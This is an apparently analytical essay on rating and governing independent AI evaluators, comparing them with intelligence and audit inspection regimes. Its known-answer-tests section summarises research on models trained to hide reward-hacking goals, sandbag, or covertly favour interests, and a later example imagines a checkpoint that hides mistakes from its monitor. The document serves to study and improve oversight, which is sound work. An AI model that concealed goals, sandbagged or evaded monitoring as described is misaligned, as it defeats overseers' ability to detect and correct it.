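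Many evaluators would read transcripts without a bonus because they care about getting the answer right. A small reward for output probably wouldn't change that. But the larger the reward, the harder it is to spend time on work that doesn't count towards it.

### Grading intelligence reports

American intelligence agencies grade their finished reports mainly on procedure. Riehle (2025) describes the process in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, drawing on more than 30 years as a US counterintelligence analyst. Each year, a group at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence takes a random sample of reports from across the agencies and grades them from 0 to 3 on the tradecraft standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203. Two graders score each report separately, then agree on a grade, which a third reviews. The graders leave out the accuracy standard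 because it is too difficult to judge.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) runs a similar programme every six months, with graders from a different division to the one that wrote the report. It publishes combined scores within the agency and doesn't use them to criticise individual analysts. The scores can therefore show where analysts need training without giving any one analyst much reason to write for the graders.

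A senior DIA official said in 2010 that the agency's reports had steadily improved against the standards. But one study that Riehle reviews found that grades can vary widely between graders, who need training to make the grades meaningful. Another concluded that the grades aren't a valid measure of analytic rigour. Tim van Gelder, who co-wrote the second study, also warned that a tired or bored grader may just look for superficial signs that a report meets the standards.

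When Riehle took charge of counterintelligence analysis at the Defense Department in 2011, the existing grading programme was producing little usable data. He introduced the DIA's process and trained the graders, but the new programme didn't last long after he left.

AI evaluators could copy the DIA's system cheaply by having two people from other organisations grade a random sample of reports. This would probably improve reporting quality, but a report with a wrong conclusion could still get full marks, as it could under Audit Cards and STREAM.

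### Inspecting financial auditors

PCAOB inspectors look more closely at the work itself. They examine an auditor's files on selected audits and check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The share of inspected audits that fail this check is the firm's Part I.A deficiency rate, named after the part of the inspection report that lists them. These are the combined rates for the four largest firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* and, for 2025, Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*:

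| Inspection year | Deficiency rate |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

The rates don't apply to audits in general, because inspectors choose most cases based on risk. Smaller firms often do much worse. In 2025, the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33%. Inspectors also found faults in 66% of the brokerage firm audits they selected, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

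It is unclear why the big firms' rate fell so sharply in 2025. Audits may have improved. Bramwell reports in *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (2026) that PCAOB staff saw progress across a broad range of firms. But CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that the trend since 2022 would have led to a rate of 17%, and notes that the PCAOB hasn't explained the much larger fall. The PCAOB had published a staff study of a smaller improvement a year earlier.

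The inspector had also changed. The PCAOB's board and inspection programme were mostly reconstituted, as reported in Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. According to Canadian Accountant, the PCAOB survived a serious attempt to abolish it, then lost 9% of its budget and about 5% of its staff. It brought 37 disciplinary cases in 2025, down from 51 the year before, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026).

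Canada had no similar fall in 2025. Its audit regulator, CPAB (2026), found significant problems in 34% of the files it inspected in 2023, 24% in 2024 and 23% in 2025. This doesn't prove that American inspectors became more lenient, because the two regulators inspect different audits and may count problems differently, but it shows why a rating is hard to interpret when the raters change at the same time as the people they rate.

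Differences between individual firms may be due to chance. In 2025, PwC's deficiency rate was 9% (6 of 64 audits). If those audits are treated as a random sample, the 95% interval from Wilson's formula is 4 to 19%, which includes the rates of the other three big firms (5%, 5% and 13%). Companies may still act on such differences. Directors who oversee companies' auditors told the PCAOB in interviews that deficiency trends and comparisons with other firms helped them judge their own auditor, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*.

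Deficiency rates can also be criticized for rewarding box-ticking. An auditor may reach the right opinion despite poor records, or miss a fraud despite excellent ones. A firm can therefore lower its rate either by doing better audits or by documenting the same audits more thoroughly. The Center for Audit Quality, the auditors' trade body, stresses in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that inspection findings aren't a comprehensive assessment of a firm. This is correct, though auditors have an interest in saying so.

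### Checking judgements against what happened

Rating analysts on accuracy is difficult. In 1951, British officials reviewed 36 intelligence assessments of Communist intentions. They classed 25 as correct, 3 as incorrect and 8 as "not yet proved incorrect", but admitted that some judgements were hedged enough to leave a wide margin for error. The count also left out events the analysts had completely missed, including the Berlin Blockade and North Korea's attack on South Korea.

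CIA analysts also tried, from the 1950s, to calculate how often their estimates were right. One of them, Abbot Smith, wrote in 1969 that he had tried it and found it impossible. Sometimes the wording of an estimate was too vague, and sometimes nobody could find out what a foreign government had decided.

David Mandel and Alan Barnes had more success in a 2014 study of Canadian intelligence forecasts about the Middle East and Africa. Two outside experts compared the forecasts with what happened. Riehle reports that only 5% were false negatives (the analysts expected an event not to happen, but it did) and 7% were false positives. But only 80% of the forecasts were clear enough to score. The accuracy may also be partly due to easy questions, since an analyst who keeps predicting that a stable government will survive will usually be right.

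If a rating ignores unclear judgements, analysts can protect their scores by writing vaguely. When ODNI's graders tested accuracy in a report covering 2015, they classed 45% of all judgements as unclear. A rating scheme for AI evaluators would need to prevent vague writing by requiring a probability, a deadline and an agreed way to decide what happened.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

Once evaluators give probabilities, a proper scoring rule can reward them for stating what they really believe. The best known is the Brier score. If r is the probability the evaluator reports, the penalty is (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. For an evaluator who believes the true probability is p:

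expected penalty = p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The evaluator can't change the first term, p(1 − p), but can reduce the second to zero by reporting r = p. Suppose an evaluator believes there is a 30% chance that outsiders will find a universal jailbreak within a month. Reporting 30% gives an expected penalty of 0.21. Reporting 10% to please the developer raises it to 0.25, and reporting 0% raises it to 0.30.

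Reputations don't work like Brier scores. Suppose a missed danger costs an evaluator's reputation ten times as much as a false alarm. If the evaluator must choose between raising an alarm and staying silent, it does best to raise the alarm when:

10 × p > 1 × (1 − p), or p > 1/11, which is about 9%

At a 10% risk, nine out of ten of these alarms would be false, and readers might start to ignore them. An evaluator that depends on the developer could have the opposite incentive. If a false alarm would harm it ten times as much as a missed danger, it would do best to stay silent unless the risk exceeded 91%. Two evaluators with these different incentives could therefore write opposite reports even if both believed the risk was 30%.

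A low threshold may be sensible if the harm would be catastrophic. But the evaluator should state the probability separately from any recommendation, so that readers can choose their own threshold.

The Brier score works badly for very rare events. If an evaluator believes that the risk of a catastrophe is 1%, the expected penalty is 0.0099 for reporting 1% and 0.01 for reporting zero. The difference is only 0.0001, so the score gives the evaluator almost no reason to work out whether the risk is 1% or zero. The score can also fail to encourage honesty if only the evaluator with the best score gets the next contract, because an evaluator that is behind may gamble on an extreme forecast.

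### Why outcomes are scarce in AI

Even a perfect scoring rule needs outcomes, and AI evaluations produce few useful ones. One reason is that a developer may act on an evaluator's warning and prevent the harm, which intelligence analysts call a self-negating prophecy. According to Riehle, the commander of Estonia's defence forces reportedly told his intelligence chief that failure was part of the job. If the chief warned of a war and the country's preparations deterred it, people would blame intelligence for a false alarm.

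The most serious harms are also rare. If nobody uses a model to build a biological weapon in the year after its release, that outcome barely distinguishes an evaluator who put the risk at one in a thousand from one who put it at one in a million.

The claims that get a clear answer are usually too few to rank evaluators. Suppose a good evaluator is right about 80% of such claims and a mediocre one is right about 60%. If the pass mark is 8 out of 10, the mediocre evaluator has a 17% chance of passing and the good one has a 32% chance of failing. Among 30 mediocre evaluators, about five would pass by luck. With 50 claims and a pass mark of 36, each of these errors would happen only about 5 or 6% of the time, but an evaluator with five clearly answered claims a year would need ten years to reach 50.

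### Known-answer tests

The main substitute for real outcomes is a known-answer test, in which the checker knows the true answer and hides it from the evaluators. The Gujarat trial used a related method, tying part of the auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. In AI, researchers can train a model to have a hidden flaw, then see whether evaluators find it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues tested evaluators' performance in their 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave four teams a model that had learned to conceal a goal related to reward hacking. Three of the teams found the goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This showed that evaluators could sometimes find a concealed goal, but four attempts at one model can't establish how often they would succeed.

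A test in which every model has a flaw also can't measure false alarms. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic therefore prepared three harmless models alongside two that were sandbagging. The harmless models could have odd habits, such as using too many double negatives.

The team of evaluators spent 160 person-hours on the models and classified only one of the five correctly. It wrongly flagged all three harmless models and wrote that it was confident that only one model should be deployed, and that model was one of the sandbaggers. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the team classified two of the five correctly.

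The team also gave a probability that each model was sandbagging, so its Brier scores can be calculated from the published figures:

| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |
| **Average Brier score** | | **0.63** | **0.45** |

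Answering 50% for every model would have earned a Brier score of 0.25, better than the evaluators did in either phase. But the rules didn't reward honest probabilities. To win, the evaluators had to put every sandbagger at 90% or more and every harmless model at 50% or less. Someone who was 75% sure that a model was sandbagging therefore had a reason to say 90%, and Taylor and colleagues think the evaluators probably did exaggerate. Rating evaluators on the Brier score itself could avoid this.

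The team also ran out of time. Later analysis suggested that if the team had trained Oak and Yew on the right tasks, it would probably have caught Oak and become less suspicious of Yew. An evaluator with four business days before a launch could easily have the same problem. Taylor and colleagues caution that one team and ten models, including five from a practice round, are too few to estimate detection rates. Someone guessing by coin toss on five models would get at most one right 19% of the time, so even the first result could be bad luck.

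People can't repeat a test once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human evaluators with an AI agent and gave it 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, for example, and another subtly favoured Russia's interests. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per attempt, and the attempt succeeded if any of them was right.

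The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone. The best extra tool, which generated many varied prompts for the model to complete, raised this to 58.0%. Tools for looking inside the model were generally less helpful, and one reduced the success rate to 22.3%. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. The average success rate across the tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest.

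A rating based on one kind of planted flaw could therefore be badly misleading, because an evaluator might do well on the easiest group and miss most of the flaws in the hardest. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, because in real work a developer would have to investigate all ten, and nine might be wrong.

Planted flaws may not resemble natural ones either. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes only a small part of a model, which may make the flaw easier to find than one that develops gradually. The models may also have real problems that nobody planted. An evaluator who reported one would get no credit, although evaluators should report such problems in practice.

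A known-answer test can use transcripts instead of a whole model. An inspector could give evaluators 200 transcripts, 20 of which contain planted cheating, and count the cases they catch and the honest runs they wrongly flag. This test would be easy to repeat each year with new transcripts. If an evaluator caught 16 of the 20, the 95% interval for its detection rate would be 58% to 92%. That is too wide to rank evaluators precisely, but the test would identify an evaluator who caught only three.

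Evaluators will probably take more care if they know that someone is testing them. Inspectors could reduce this problem by mixing planted transcripts into real work, with the organisation's consent. The inspectors would have to remove the planted transcripts before publication, or they could end up in a report that a regulator relies on.

### Accreditation and an inspector of evaluators

Customers can't easily tell which evaluators are competent. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that he feels bad for clients for this reason. Of the institutions the field lacks, he would build accreditation first. Brown's firm could benefit from accreditation, and Fathom campaigns for independent verification, but neither needs to exaggerate the problem, since a hospital that can't test a model itself probably can't test the evaluator either.

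Brundage and colleagues propose tiered accreditation. The basic tier would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with further endorsements for specialties such as biosecurity. They also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It would be a nonprofit that would need government approval for its standards and could inspect evaluators, fine them and revoke their accreditation.

One proposed inspection method is re-performance, in which a second evaluator with the same access repeats the work. Another proposal is to measure whether different evaluators reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Both checks can be done before any real-world outcome is known, but two evaluators can agree and both be wrong. Known-answer tests would help catch these shared errors.

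The lack of agreed criteria is also a problem for accreditation. If an accrediting body sets detailed rules now, it may reward methods that are out of date within a year. Brundage and colleagues also warn of Goodhart's Law, the tendency for people to pursue a measure instead of the goal behind it once the measure becomes a target. They recommend keeping goals general and stable while letting practices change quickly. This would keep the rules current, but inspectors could judge general goals less consistently.

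Accreditation could also keep out small evaluators, which may be the best at a narrow subject but lack the resources for much paperwork. Brundage and colleagues would let unaccredited specialists do limited work, such as technical analysis, under an accredited lead auditor. An accrediting body could also charge small organisations lower fees and base most of the qualification on known-answer tests, which depend more on skill than on administrative staff.

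The inspector would need protection too. Brundage and colleagues want it to have several sources of funding, board members appointed by more than one government, and strong representation from outside the AI and auditing industries. The PCAOB's experience suggests that funding alone won't be enough. Public companies and broker-dealers pay for it, but it still lost staff and money after a change of government. In June 2026, it also proposed dropping a rule requiring the largest auditors to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls (Corso, 2026, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*).

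Because there are only a few dozen evaluators, an inspector would also struggle to find experts who had never worked for the evaluators they inspect or for a competitor. It could check its own staff by giving them files with planted errors and publishing how many they found. If the inspector's findings then fell sharply, as the PCAOB's did in 2025, these results would give outsiders some evidence about whether the evaluators had improved or the inspectors had become less thorough.

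For now, such an inspector should probably use ratings to find serious weaknesses, not to rank evaluators. The samples are too small for fine distinctions, and ranking evaluators would give them a strong reason to concentrate on whatever the ranking measured. An evaluator that repeatedly misses obvious planted flaws should lose its accreditation, but a difference of one or two flaws between competent evaluators shouldn't decide who gets the next contract.

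## How does feedback from report users improve or distort evaluations?

Inspectors can check whether an evaluator finds planted flaws, but only the people who use its reports can say whether those reports helped them. Feedback can answer four different questions:

| Question | Who can usually answer it | What an evaluator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Did the report answer the user's question? | The user, straight away | Which tests to run next time, and which to drop |
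| Did the user understand it? | Someone who compares the user's reading with what the evaluator meant | Which words, charts or caveats mislead readers |
| Was it factually right? | People who can see the model, the tasks or the data, often the developer | Whether the set-up, scoring or analysis was wrong |
| What happened afterwards? | The user, and sometimes outsiders, months later | Whether the report changed a decision, and how its predictions turned out |

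A favorable answer to one feedback question is weak evidence about a report's other qualities. For example, a hospital could be delighted with a report that answers its question clearly but wrongly. Asking users how satisfied they were mostly measures whether the report seemed relevant and clear, and people who collect feedback often ask little else.

### A committee of intelligence users

American intelligence agencies have tried for decades to learn what their readers think. In November 1971, President Nixon ordered them to improve their work, and a month later a new National Security Council Intelligence Committee met for the first time. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, chaired it, and most of its members were senior officials who used intelligence. Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, told the meeting that the agencies had never before had a formal way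 to hear from their main readers. *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* (Marchio, 2026) tells the committee's history from declassified records.

A working group did most of the committee's work. It began by asking members what intelligence they needed, but Kissinger's staff didn't reply, according to an internal memo, *History of NSCIC Working Group Activities* (1973). Helms then agreed to ask Kissinger by letter how well the official list of priorities matched the White House's needs. The letter went out in February 1972 and had received no formal reply by July 1973.

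The group also considered sending readers a questionnaire about the scope, quality, timeliness and usefulness of particular publications. Members dropped the idea because earlier questionnaires had disappointed them. A 1969 survey on a series of reference works on foreign countries suggests a likely reason. Almost 99% of the returned forms reported some use, according to *Summary of 1969 User Survey* (1972), but people who never open a publication seldom fill in a form about it. Suppose 1,000 people receive a report and 400 use it. If half of the users return the form but only 2 of the other 600 do, 200 of the 202 forms (99%) will report some use.

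The group turned to case studies instead. By July 1973 it had approved seven and finished five. The most important covered the 1971 war between India and Pakistan. It found that senior officials needed to state their questions formally at the start of a crisis, because informal requests left analysts unsure what mattered most. It also recommended that the agencies provide better summaries. The committee was due to discuss the study in November 1972, but the meeting never took place. Another study needed only the director's signature before it went to the managers who could act on it, but he still hadn't signed it three months later.

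The group resumed meeting in October 1974 after a 15-month gap. This time almost all the participants were users, and their feedback was more specific. Robert Ellsworth, an assistant secretary of defense, complained that conclusions were presented without their uncertainties and that readers had no good way to comment. He also preferred a rough draft on time to a finished paper too late. In response, intelligence staff listed people readers could contact and began work on a handbook and a paper about uncertainty.

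In 1975 the group planned its own survey of four daily publications, which would first ask senior readers for their general impressions, then about individual articles at least once a week. The survey never ran, and President Ford abolished the committee in February 1976.

Marchio gives several reasons why the effort failed. Kissinger and the other senior members had little time for it, and by November 1973 Kissinger had formally answered none of the group's six requests. At first, too many members came from the agencies and were reluctant to criticise their own work. Later members came from the users' departments, but some were staff officers who didn't use the reports themselves. Scandals and changes of leadership also distracted everyone.

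The agencies resisted too. John Huizenga, who ran the office that wrote national estimates, objected to letting policymakers help set an estimate's terms because he thought intelligence had to stay separate from policy. Another official compared policymakers to supermarket customers, who could comment on the meat but not issue guidelines on feeding the poultry. These objections protected the agencies' own freedom, but they also identified a real risk that users who help choose the questions may also influence the answers.

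The effort did leave some lasting changes. Ford's order required the National Security Council to review the quality and timeliness of intelligence twice a year, and one result was the Intelligence Community Staff's *An Assessment of National Foreign Intelligence Production* (1976). The agencies had also created a group of senior officers in 1973, partly to keep in touch with policymakers. According to a memo in the National Intelligence Council's *Marketing of Intelligence* (1982), these officers were supposed to spend well over half their time on such contact, but writing estimates gradually took over. A small evaluator could easily let report writing displace conversations with past readers, since only the reports have deadlines.

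### What later surveys measured

The agencies did eventually survey senior officials. They got 133 responses from former members of the Carter administration and, in 1988, 234 from the Reagan administration. *Surveying Intelligence Consumers* (1989), an article in a classified journal, compares the two surveys but gives no response rates. The 1988 answers varied with the purpose of the intelligence:

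| Purpose | Satisfied or very satisfied | Called it essential |
|---|---|---|
| Background on world affairs | 93% | 8% |
| The official's own area of responsibility | 89% | 71% |
| Support for decisions | 73% | 15% |

Officials were therefore most satisfied with the intelligence that they needed least. An average across the three rows would have concealed this.

When an open-ended question asked how the agencies could improve, nearly half of the officials wanted them to be more responsive, for example by answering faster or addressing specific needs. Only about 15% asked for better substance or quality. This may be either because the analysis was good or because readers can notice a late report much more easily than a wrong one. The surveys can't separate these explanations because they collected opinions and didn't compare the agencies' judgements with events.

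The surveys' wording also skewed their results in opposite directions, because the earlier one offered more negative answer options about usefulness and the later one offered more positive options. A sceptical official replying to the National Intelligence Council's memo had warned in 1982 that "Surveys will give you any answer you want."

Both surveys also showed that decision-makers often receive reports through someone else. Nearly 65% of the Reagan officials said that their staff summarised or edited at least some of their intelligence. Half said one reason was the need to identify or emphasise support for current policy concerns. *Interviews of NSC/White House Staff Members*, based on interviews from the Kissinger years, had already concluded that the real audience was "almost always the staffs". An AI evaluator should likewise ask for feedback from the legislator's aide or procurement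 officer who summarises its report, and check whether the summary kept the caveats.

Requests are an imperfect guide to what readers value. The CIA's analysts spent over 60% of their effort on daily briefs, periodicals and formal studies, few of which anyone had requested. They spent about 10% on oral briefings, which readers requested far more often. The article that reports these figures sensibly recommends moving some effort to briefings. But officials rated long studies about as useful as daily reports, even though they spent less time reading the studies. If AI evaluators did only what readers requested, they might cut work that readers would find useful once they read it.

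### How satisfied readers can mislead an evaluator

Readers can become less satisfied with an evaluator's reports even as the reports become more accurate. Suppose an evaluator delivers every report on time, but 20% contain a serious error. Readers notice one error in ten, so they complain about 2% of the reports. The evaluator then adds a week of checking, which halves the error rate but makes half of the reports late. If readers complain about every late report, they now complain about roughly half of all reports.

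The evaluator would learn the wrong lesson from those complaints, especially if its rating or next contract depended on them. It should still take them seriously, because even a perfect report may be useless after the launch. It could send the main findings on time, marked as provisional, and finish the checks afterwards.

Readers may also prefer reports that tell them what they want to hear. When the working group discussed in 1973 how to measure quality, Edward Proctor, the CIA's head of analysis, said that the number of readers didn't matter: "If the one most important customer is happy, that is the key." That customer's satisfaction is a reasonable test of whether a report was useful but a poor test of whether it was right, particularly if the customer has already announced a policy.

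Intelligence is politicised when analysts or their managers bend a judgement to suit the people in power. In a well-known case from the Vietnam War, CIA analysts thought in 1967 that the enemy had around 500,000 people under arms or in support, including part-time militia. American commanders in Saigon wanted to leave out the militia, which kept the total below 300,000. They worried that a much higher figure would undermine public claims of progress. The CIA gave way, and the national estimate that November used the lower total. Less than three months later, the enemy attacked cities across South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive. The report of the Pike Committee, a congressional inquiry into the intelligence agencies, devoted a section to the dispute, under the heading of a "failure to adapt to a new kind of war".

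The commanders reasonably argued that poorly armed villagers weren't equivalent to regular troops. This made the pressure harder to resist, because people could give in to it by choosing a category rather than stating a false number. AI evaluators face similar choices when they decide how to count refusals and reward hacks. The best protection is to publish the result under each defensible method, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol, so that readers can see how much it depends on the method.

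The commanders were also in much the same position as an AI developer. They supplied much of the evidence, the estimate reflected on their performance, and they were among its most important readers.

Other audiences may push evaluators the opposite way. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that journalists, company founders and social media users reward frightening findings, and that a headline works almost as well when a model misbehaves 1% of the time as when it misbehaves 50% of the time. He adds that developers can benefit too, because a dangerous model sounds powerful. His argument is plausible, but he doesn't measure how often evaluators respond to these incentives. An evaluator can check its own work by comparing the findings in its summaries and press releases with the full set of results.

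### When the developer comments first

A developer knows things about its model that an evaluator can't easily discover. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) considers regular technical discussions with the developer's staff important before and during a test. It also wants to see the developer's internal results, to compare them with its own and investigate any large differences.

Corrections from the subject of a report can help, as when METR researchers corrected the forum post that reanalysed their data. The exchange took place in public comments, so anyone could follow it.

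Feedback alone cannot fix some problems. After the configuration fault in its tests of GPT-5.5, AISI would have needed a working version and more time to determine whether the final safeguards held.

The evaluator has to distinguish corrections from attempts at persuasion. In the earlier 50-task example, the developer might point out that 6 of the 20 passes were reward hacks, which the evaluator can confirm in the transcripts. The developer might then argue that the five refusals should count as failures because customers would meet them too. Counting them that way is right for a claim about the product, but wrong for a claim about what the model could do without its safeguards. If the evaluator accepts both comments without considering which claim it is making, it will report 30% to a government that needed to know the figure could be 41%.

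A developer can bias a report even if all its comments are correct. Suppose a draft contains 20 errors, of which 10 make the model look too dangerous and 10 make it look too safe. The developer has more reason to look for the first group. If it points out 8 of those and 2 of the others, the report will have half as many errors, but 2 of the remaining errors will overstate the danger and 8 will understate it, so the report will now be biased in the developer's favour. An outside specialist who looks for errors that make the model seem too safe would help reduce this bias.

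The developer's power at this stage depends on its arrangement with the evaluator. For example, SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish, but METR doesn't.

These arrangements show where a developer could soften a finding, but not whether it did. A correction may leave a trace, such as a new score or a footnote, but readers of the final report can't tell if an evaluator changed "serious" to "notable" after a phone call.

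### What different users need to know

Overall satisfaction can hide large differences between groups of users. In the 1988 survey, 27% of officials were dissatisfied with intelligence to support decisions. Dissatisfaction was 38% at the State Department, 30% at the Defense Department and 17% at the White House, but only 7% at other agencies, which mostly dealt with economics. Those agencies also relied more on intelligence liaison officers, whose job included finding out what officials needed. The article proposes giving every senior foreign policy official a similar officer. The survey doesn't show that the liaison officers caused the higher satisfaction, but the proposal is worth trying.

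AI evaluators have even more varied readers, and some have already shown what they need by their actions. The insurers that exclude AI-related harm, for example, need estimates of how often a failure will occur and what it will cost, and a score on a set of hacking tasks gives them neither. SecureBio's three-year role in the European Commission's monitoring suggests that officials need results they can compare over time, which unrelated launch reports wouldn't provide. A hospital needs to know how the product on sale, with its safeguards on, performs on work like its own.

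Regulators also need findings that people with different views will read the same way. Leicht describes a recurring dispute over reports that a model did something dangerous under certain conditions. Worried readers focus on the dangerous behaviour, while sceptics reply that the evaluators prompted it. He thinks this dispute makes it harder to agree on thresholds for restricting a model. He suggests evaluators focus more on what models tend to do, and explain how much a model's help would add to real harm.

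Evaluators could test readers' understanding of a report without waiting for a policy dispute. They could give one version of a summary to 100 procurement officers and a second version to another 100, then ask both groups questions with correct answers. For AISI's tests of GPT-5.5, one question might be whether the results show that the model can break into a well-defended company. The correct answer is no, because AISI's conclusion covered only weakly defended networks.

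If 50% of readers answered correctly after reading the first version and 70% after reading the second, the 95% interval for the improvement would be about 7 to 33 percentage points. That would be enough to choose the second version, even if readers said they preferred the first.

### Ways to keep the benefit

Evaluators and users can agree on the questions before testing starts. The India-Pakistan study supports this, since it found that vague and informal requests left analysts without clear direction. But agreeing on questions helps only if evaluators then focus on them. When intelligence staff reviewed reports on several regions in 1974, one reviewer found that analysts had not focused on the official list of key questions. Huizenga's objection also applies, because a developer could agree only to questions with comfortable answers. The evaluator should keep the right to add its own questions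 and should say who proposed each one.

When sharing a draft for review, the evaluator can ask for factual corrections on one form and disagreements about interpretation on another. Each correction would identify the sentence, the alleged error and the evidence. The evaluator would check each correction and record whether the text changed. The evaluator could answer disagreements about interpretation without changing the text. Some comments will mix the two, such as a claim that a task is unrealistic. The evaluator can treat the factual claims about the task as corrections and the judgment that it is unrealistic as an opinion.

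Publishing the comments alongside the report would make softening easier to detect and give developers a fair chance to disagree in public. The main drawback is that the comments may contain trade secrets or details that would help attackers, so some would need redactions. A developer could also write a long, polished reply that attracts more attention than the report. A word limit or a short response from the evaluator on the same page would reduce this problem. Developers may still make their most important requests by phone, so the evaluator should keep notes of those calls and publish any request to change a conclusion.

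In the last of these designs, the user writes a note, perhaps six months later, saying what they decided and whether the report made a difference. Leicht worries that people will learn to ignore evaluations if developers keep launching models after alarming results without visible consequences. A note could show that the developer added a safeguard, or that it read the warning and launched anyway. But the note could also be self-serving, for example if a developer credits the report for a delay it had already planned, so it should cite something outsiders can check, such as a changed launch date or a new restriction.

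The committee's history suggests that busy people won't write such notes unless the task is very easy. Marshall, the member of Kissinger's staff who pressed hardest for feedback, recommended mixing short and long questionnaires with different interview styles to sustain the effort. He also thought an energetic, common-sense approach mattered more than elaborate statistics. An evaluator could ask users by phone what they decided, which finding mattered most, and what they had wanted to know but couldn't find. It should call people who ignored the report as well as those who praised it.

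A small evaluator that can make only one of these changes should start with the two forms. They take little extra time or money, and they let the evaluator use a developer's knowledge of its model without adopting its interpretation of the results.

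## What do contracts, standards and laws require of evaluators?

A developer's comments on a draft carry much more weight if its contract with the evaluator also lets it block publication. In 2026, evaluators got most of their rights from contracts with developers. NPR reported around the end of September that no law yet in force required third-party evaluations of AI models.

Six kinds of clause largely decide an evaluator's position:

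| Clause | What the evaluator should check |
|---|---|
| Scope | Whether it can add tests after seeing the first results |
| Access | Which versions of the model it will see, how deeply, and for how many days |
| Confidentiality | Whether its own findings count as the developer's secrets |
| Publication | Whether the developer can refuse, on what grounds, and how soon it must answer |
| Payment | Whether any of the money depends on the result |
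| Conflicts of interest | Whether it must disclose other business, shares and personal ties |

### OpenAI's published contract terms

Developers rarely reveal these clauses, but OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) has an appendix with excerpts from the company's agreements with outside testers. The excerpts seem to come from more than one agreement, because the evaluator is a "Supplier" in some and a "Researcher" in another.

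Under the supplier terms, the evaluator can use its work in academic publications if they are non-commercial, reveal no confidential information and have OpenAI's written approval. Confidential information covers unreleased models, everything those models produce, the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the agreement. Snapshots that OpenAI never releases stay confidential.

The researcher terms are looser and let evaluators publish non-commercial research without approval if it is on a version that OpenAI has made generally available. Most other information stops being confidential after two years, but trade secrets stay protected as long as they are secret. Evaluators may also disclose what a law or court order requires, but they must try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI seek a protective order.

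OpenAI's researcher terms make it easier to publish good news about a released model than bad news about the versions that came before it. Suppose an evaluator working under these terms tests a checkpoint in March and finds that it hides mistakes from the software that monitors it. In April, OpenAI releases a later version without this fault. The evaluator can test the public version and publish the result without asking anyone. To publish the March finding, the evaluator must get OpenAI's written approval or wait two years, or longer if the finding reveals a trade secret.

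OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it links to reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular published after such a review. But the excerpts don't restrict OpenAI to those two grounds for refusing permission to publish, or set a deadline for its answer. An evaluator with more bargaining power would ask for both limits in writing.

An evaluator's freedom to publish its conclusions can depend on the developer's goodwill, as it did in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. They had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR made no changes to its conclusions or tone. METR nevertheless warned readers that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that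 relied on non-public information, and therefore asked them not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR volunteered this warning, and a less candid evaluator might not have told readers about the developer's veto.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, though some decline payment. It never makes payment depend on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to write a favorable report, but assessors may still hope that one will bring them repeat work.

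The scope of the work also determines who draws the conclusions. In what OpenAI calls an independent evaluation, outsiders use their own methods and make their own assessment. In expert probing, specialists try out the model and fill in surveys, and OpenAI uses their answers in its own assessment. A third type is the methodology review. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, it trained versions of them to be as dangerous as possible. It asked outsiders to review that work because few outsiders had the computing infrastructure to repeat it. OpenAI recorded which of their recommendations it adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others. Any developer could do the same with little extra work.

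### AEF-1, clause by clause

Evaluators have tried to agree on a minimum that they can all ask of developers in AEF-1, "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations". Version 1 was last updated on 4 December 2025, according to the reference list of *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). People from Transluce, METR and SecureBio helped write the standard, so it mainly reflects what evaluators want from developers.

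SecureBio explains how it meets each part of the standard. The access row below also draws on a summary by Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*

| Part of AEF-1 | What it covers | How SecureBio applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Access and resources | Enough time, computing power and technical access: at least open-ended queries, ideally the model's internals | Asks for versions without safety filters or safety training, and states in its report if access was too limited |
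| Conflicts of interest | Money and relationships that could bias the evaluator | Discloses whether it took funding, and never accepts funding that depends on results |
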